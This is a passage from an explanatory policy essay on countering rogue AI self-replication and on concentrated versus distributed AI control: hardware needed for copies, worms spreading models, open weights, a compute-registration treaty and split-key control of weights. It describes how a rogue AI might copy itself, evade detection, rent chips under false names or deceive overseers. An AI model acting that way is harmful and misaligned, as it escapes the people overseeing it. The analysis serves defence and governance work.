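Vermeer concludes that the existing tools probably wouldn't work, that preventing a crisis is therefore essential, and that governments should plan a joint response in advance. The first conclusion depends partly on which options the paper considers. A country acting alone at short notice can't get many companies and governments to act together, which is the method that worked best against botnets. Vermeer acknowledges this by recommending joint planning, so the paper gives stronger reasons to doubt an improvised response than to doubt that removal could work at all.

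### Would scattered copies be weak or easy to find?

The most capable models need far more hardware than a television box or an ordinary server has. Nolan reports estimates that some frontier models have more than 5 trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, one copy would need at least 125 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Ten thousand copies would need 1.25 million such chips, nearly as much computing power as the largest known data centre has. Even at half a byte per weight, the copies would need over 300,000 chips. A rogue AI couldn't take over that many chips without an owner noticing that their expensive hardware was doing other work.

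Moving the weights would also attract attention. O'Reilly says that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every break-in would be like walking through a china shop "swinging around a ball and chain". Anthropic's researchers see the same difficulty for small models on household devices. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, there would be a tradeoff between how quickly a worm spread and how well it stayed hidden, which helps the defenders.

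Air and colleagues are less confident about detection, because AI companies move files of this size all the time. Each copy in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while a typical company takes ten days to discover an intruder. Even if the copying were easy to see, it might finish before anyone noticed.

A rogue AI could also spread a smaller model. The 27-billion-weight Qwen model that crossed three continents needs only about one chip per copy, so 10,000 copies would use a tiny fraction of the world's supply. They would be much less capable than a frontier model, and those on household devices would be very slow. But a botnet can do damage without powerful machines, as Mirai did with cameras. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking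 than about an AI acting on its own.

If most infected devices depend on a few with AI chips, as in Guan and colleagues' worm, those few are the obvious ones to remove first. The researchers point out that removing any single machine would not stop the worm. But suitable chips are still rare among computers that outsiders can reach, so finding and removing the machines that have them could leave the others with nothing to direct them.

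The hardware objection is therefore convincing for frontier models in 2026. An AI would need large data centres to run many copies of such a model, and their owners can switch the machines off once they know what is running on them. The AI might rent the chips under a false name or steal customers' access to a commercial model, but a company can close those accounts too. This protection weakens as better training methods make small models more capable.

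Reducing the number of easy targets would help against copies of any size. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that defences that could stop a hostile AI's attempts to do harm would also protect against people who attacked using an obedient AI or open weights. Nobody knows how to build defences that would hold against a superintelligence, but Bailey recommends familiar measures against the models in these tests, such as patching and isolating devices and using good passwords. Britain already bans easily guessed default passwords on internet-connected devices.

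## Many owners instead of one

If a company runs its model at a hundred sites, the service is hard to interrupt, but one board still controls every site. If a hundred organisations each own a model of similar ability, no single order, sale or coup affects every model. This makes AI harder to seize and harder to restrain. A few competing owners probably give most of the protection against a seizure, while each additional owner adds to the danger of a catastrophe.

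### Why more sites don't mean more owners

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, criticised the company for centralising power in an "unaccountable board of five people", according to Fortune (2023). Doubling the number of OpenAI's data centres would not have made that power less centralised.

AI can have many owners in two ways. Several companies may each build a model and keep its weights private, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. A government that wanted to stop all of them would have to send a few orders instead of one. Alternatively, a developer may publish its weights for anyone to run. If the US government's June 2026 order had concerned an open-weight model, the developer could have closed its own service, but nobody could have switched off the downloaded copies or listed who had them.

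### The case for spreading control

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls for speeding up technologies that are better for protecting than for attacking, without giving more power to a central authority. Examples include air filters, secure software, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions.

Buterin distrusts central authorities because they may be the source of the danger. The Covid pandemic may have started with government-funded research, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The origin of Covid is still disputed, but the argument about AI doesn't depend on it. Buterin thinks a military is the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and he expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from any safety law they pass.

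Suppose the head of an AI company used the company's model to help seize a government. If nobody else had a comparable system, officials might not detect the plot. If three other companies had comparable systems, the plotters would control only one of the four, and officials could use the others to look for intrusions, check the plotters' claims and repair government computers.

The defender's AI may not need to be the strongest. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a superintelligent AI wipes out humanity around 2030. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that if the strongest AI could cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then.

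Open weights spread control further, because people who hold their own copy don't need a company's permission to use it. A hospital or a small country with its own copy wouldn't lose it in a shutdown like the one in June. Outside researchers can also search open weights for a hidden loyalty without asking the developer for access. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) adds that users can modify these models to suit their needs and collaborate on them more easily.

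In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration considered whether to restrict open weights. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. That was reasonable for the models of 2024, but today's models are far better at hacking.

Governments can also spread control without publishing every model. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* describes a later essay in which Buterin recommends building products that work with a dominant company's products without the company's consent, so that customers can leave more easily.

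### The case against

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back, because we can't un-invent a technology.

Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. They require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have the weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the research would have failed, because other scientists would have rediscovered the method. Someone would soon have destroyed a city, and others would have followed.

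The hypothesis is that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation as long as police can't reliably stop individuals before they act, states can't reliably solve their shared problems, and people have very varied motives. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it's false.

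Reducing the number of such people would lower the risk only a little. Suppose we have no idea how many of them it would take to cause a catastrophe, and so treat every order of magnitude up to some large number *M* as equally likely. If the residual contains *N* people, the chance that they are enough is ln *N* ÷ ln *M*, and halving *N* reduces the risk by a fraction ln 2 ÷ ln *N*. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which means at least 8,000 people worldwide. Halving a residual of 8,000 cuts the risk by only 7.7%, which is within Bostrom's rough range of 5% to 10%.

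If an open-weight model made mass killing easy, its developer would have given that ability to anyone able to run it and couldn't take it back. The most reckless user would then determine the risk, however careful everyone else was. The UK's AI Security Institute calls the open release of models with dangerous capabilities "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Anthropic warns that open copies of powerful models spread beyond any single government's control, though it sells closed models and has a commercial interest in saying so.

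Hacking already provides some evidence of this. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Anyone can run that model, so no company can stop an attacker by closing an account.

### How many owners are enough?

The two sides are partly worried about different harms. Other owners may be able to stop someone who tries to seize power, but they can't undo the release of an engineered virus. If each owner independently has a 5% chance of misusing its AI, adding owners makes an unopposed seizure of power less likely, because every owner would have to take part, but makes it more likely that at least one owner releases a virus.

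| Number of owners | Chance that all misuse it | Chance that at least one does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |
| 20 | practically zero | 64% |
| 100 | practically zero | 99% |

Going from one owner to three removes nearly all the danger in the middle column, so further owners add little protection. The danger in the right-hand column keeps rising as owners are added. The chance that a typical person who downloads a model would attempt mass murder is far below 5%, but a great many people could download one. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try is 63%.

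The table makes a small group of owners look safer than it is, because their decisions aren't independent. One government could put pressure on three companies in the same country, and their chief executives might all prefer to avoid a conflict. The table also assumes that the honest owners' AI is good enough to stop the dishonest one's. Even so, it suggests that competition between a few developers is easier to defend than giving the most dangerous capabilities to everyone.

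### What each side can answer

Bostrom's general remedy is much stronger policing and global governance. In the most extreme version, everyone wears a device that continuously uploads video and sound for an AI to check. Bostrom doesn't claim this would be worth it overall, and concedes that a world government would be a single point of failure, because political progress might end for good if the wrong people captured it.

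Buterin uses the same scenario as an example of where fear of technology can lead, and would build defences instead. Bostrom also wants protective technology to come first, but points out that this doesn't solve the problem if attackers keep the advantage at every level of technology. Buterin largely agrees. He criticises people who promote decentralised AI without caring about defence, because a world where attacking is easy will end up with either a catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection and never gives up power.

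The disagreement is less about principles than about whether defence can win, and the answer probably differs from one danger to another. Defending software looks fairly promising, since a developer can fix a flaw once and send the fix to everyone, but people have to install it. The Conficker worm spread widely even though Microsoft had already released a fix for the flaw it used. Defending against biological threats looks harder, because there is no equivalent way to protect people's lungs, and air filters would have to go into millions of buildings.

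The weaker AI also has to stay close behind the stronger one. A four-month gap matters little if progress is steady, but if automated research sped progress up as sharply as Davidson thinks it might, the same gap could make the second-strongest AI useless as a defence. Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* therefore works much better if takeoff is gradual than if it is sudden.

### How far control has already spread

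The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that they had trailed by an average of four months since January, up from about three months in October 2025, on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April by the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days later and scored 159.4.

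The gap may be wider than that. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, intentionally or not, so the private tests probably measure the gap more accurately.

In its newest estimate, from October 2026, Epoch AI puts open-weight models six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The AI Security Institute had earlier put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute notes that this delay gives defenders with access to the best closed models some time to prepare. All these estimates are under a year, so a closed model's dangerous abilities will probably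 be publicly available within a year unless developers stop publishing weights.

People who have a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. Tunguz, an investor, notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. With servers and networking, these would cost around $900,000. A university or a medium-sized company could afford that, but a household couldn't.

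Serving millions of people takes far more chips, and chips are getting scarcer relative to demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Five companies own most of the chips. Open weights have therefore spread ownership of models much further than ownership of compute, and anyone who wants to run a big model at scale will usually have to rent chips from a company that can refuse to provide them.

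Cloud companies can't block models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, because people can run them on their own computers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models of this size matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

### How a treaty could limit AI with many owners

Large-scale AI still depends on chips, so governments could regulate the chips no matter who owned the models. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI until people can develop it safely. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, and a coalition of states led by the United States and China would monitor it. The largest known data centre has about 92,000 times the threshold's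 computing power, while a home computer is far below it.

According to Rahman's MIRI paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), the agreement would also ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²².

Someone could evade the original rule by dividing a training run among many clusters, each too small to register, and connecting them over the internet. The agreement already banned this, because it counted chips that work together as one cluster wherever they were. But an inspector who found one small cluster might be unable to prove that it was part of a larger one.

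Rahman built a simulator to estimate what this would cost. The hardware for a run of 10²⁴ operations would cost about $1.6 million. Exceeding the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties would cost $31 million, and exceeding California's threshold of 10²⁶ would cost $3.8 billion. The most expensive run would produce a model only about as good as one trained with a fifth as much compute in a normal data centre. The estimates for this run are the least certain, because the largest real distributed run used about 1/200 as much compute.

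MIRI responds by limiting memory as well as speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster just under the original limit could have about 4,000 gigabytes, enough to train quite a large model. Under the new rule, owners must also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier model and requires five times as many clusters.

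The larger number of clusters may matter more than the cost, because tens of thousands of clusters would need technicians to install and repair them, and any technician could report the project. Rahman also recommends rewarding whistleblowers, tracking chips from the factory onward, and using ordinary intelligence work. Rahman expects little from limiting internet speeds or monitoring traffic.

The memory limit also affects people who only want to run a model. Stored at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 would still be too large for an unregistered cluster, but Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion weights, would just fit. Registration would let governments see who was running the largest open-weight models, but not who was running smaller ones. The agreement could stop people from training more capable models, but it couldn't recall models already published.

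The training limit would become outdated as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling sixfold a year, in about 15 months a run of 10²⁴ operations will achieve what takes 10²⁵ today. MIRI's agreement would therefore restrict AI research too. Rahman assumes this would slow improvement to 50% a year, in which case the same tenfold reduction would take nearly six years.

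A state might also refuse to comply. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI considers enforcing the agreement through sanctions and even the destruction of infrastructure. Destroying a nuclear power's infrastructure would carry the same risk of war as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The agreement would also give the states that monitor everyone else's chips a lot of power, so it would need to bind their own armed forces.

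### Few sites, several keys

A compromise would be to run a powerful system at a few sites but require several parties to agree before anyone used or changed it. Some nuclear weapons have been controlled this way. Around 1960, Britain hosted American Thor missiles that could be launched only if a British and an American officer each turned a key.

The parties could encrypt an AI system's weights and divide the key among themselves. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key into, for example, five pieces so that any three can rebuild it but any two reveal nothing about it. The chips would also have to keep the weights secret while using them, and prove to all the parties which program was running. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests a similar arrangement for countries that want to test one another's models. They would run only code that both had approved, inside a protected part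 of the chip called a trusted execution environment. MIRI treats secure chips as a subject for further research, so it isn't safe to assume that existing ones would withstand a government with physical access to them.

The number of parties that must agree makes a big difference. Suppose there are five parties, and each independently has a 5% chance of approving a harmful use and a 10% chance of refusing a good one.

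| Who must approve | Harmful use goes ahead | Good use is blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single owner | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 41% |

A majority does better than a single owner on both counts. Requiring everyone's consent protects best against misuse, but it blocks so much that the parties would be tempted to build their own systems. The number of parties who must agree could depend on the decision. Any one of the five parties might be able to pause the system, three might be enough to approve an ordinary use, and all five might have to agree before anyone retrained or copied the model.

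Buterin suggests a similar idea for hardware, as a last resort if legal liability for harm isn't enough. Every industrial AI chip would stop working unless three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all signed an approval each week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its army. In a crisis, the bodies could cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

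The rule would need to be very reliable. If each body independently had a 1% chance of missing a signature in any week, there would be a 79% chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year. A 0.1% chance would still give 14%. A grace period of a few weeks would prevent most accidents, but would also give a rogue AI that much longer to run.

Shared control of an obedient AI would force a would-be dictator to win over several independent parties. Shared control would also help against a rogue AI if any one party could stop the system alone, because the AI would have to deceive them all. It would help much less if they all relied on the same monitoring reports. The country hosting the data center could also seize it. That country couldn't read properly encrypted weights, but it could run another model on the chips unless the chips themselves required outside approval.

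An agreement over one model wouldn't restrain the owners of other models, and open-weight developers might match that model within months. Buterin's rule is better in this respect because it would cover every model on industrial hardware. It wouldn't cover consumer devices, though, and Buterin expects that laptops will probably be able to do whatever supercomputers could do five years earlier. He therefore sees the rule as a way to gain time to build defences.
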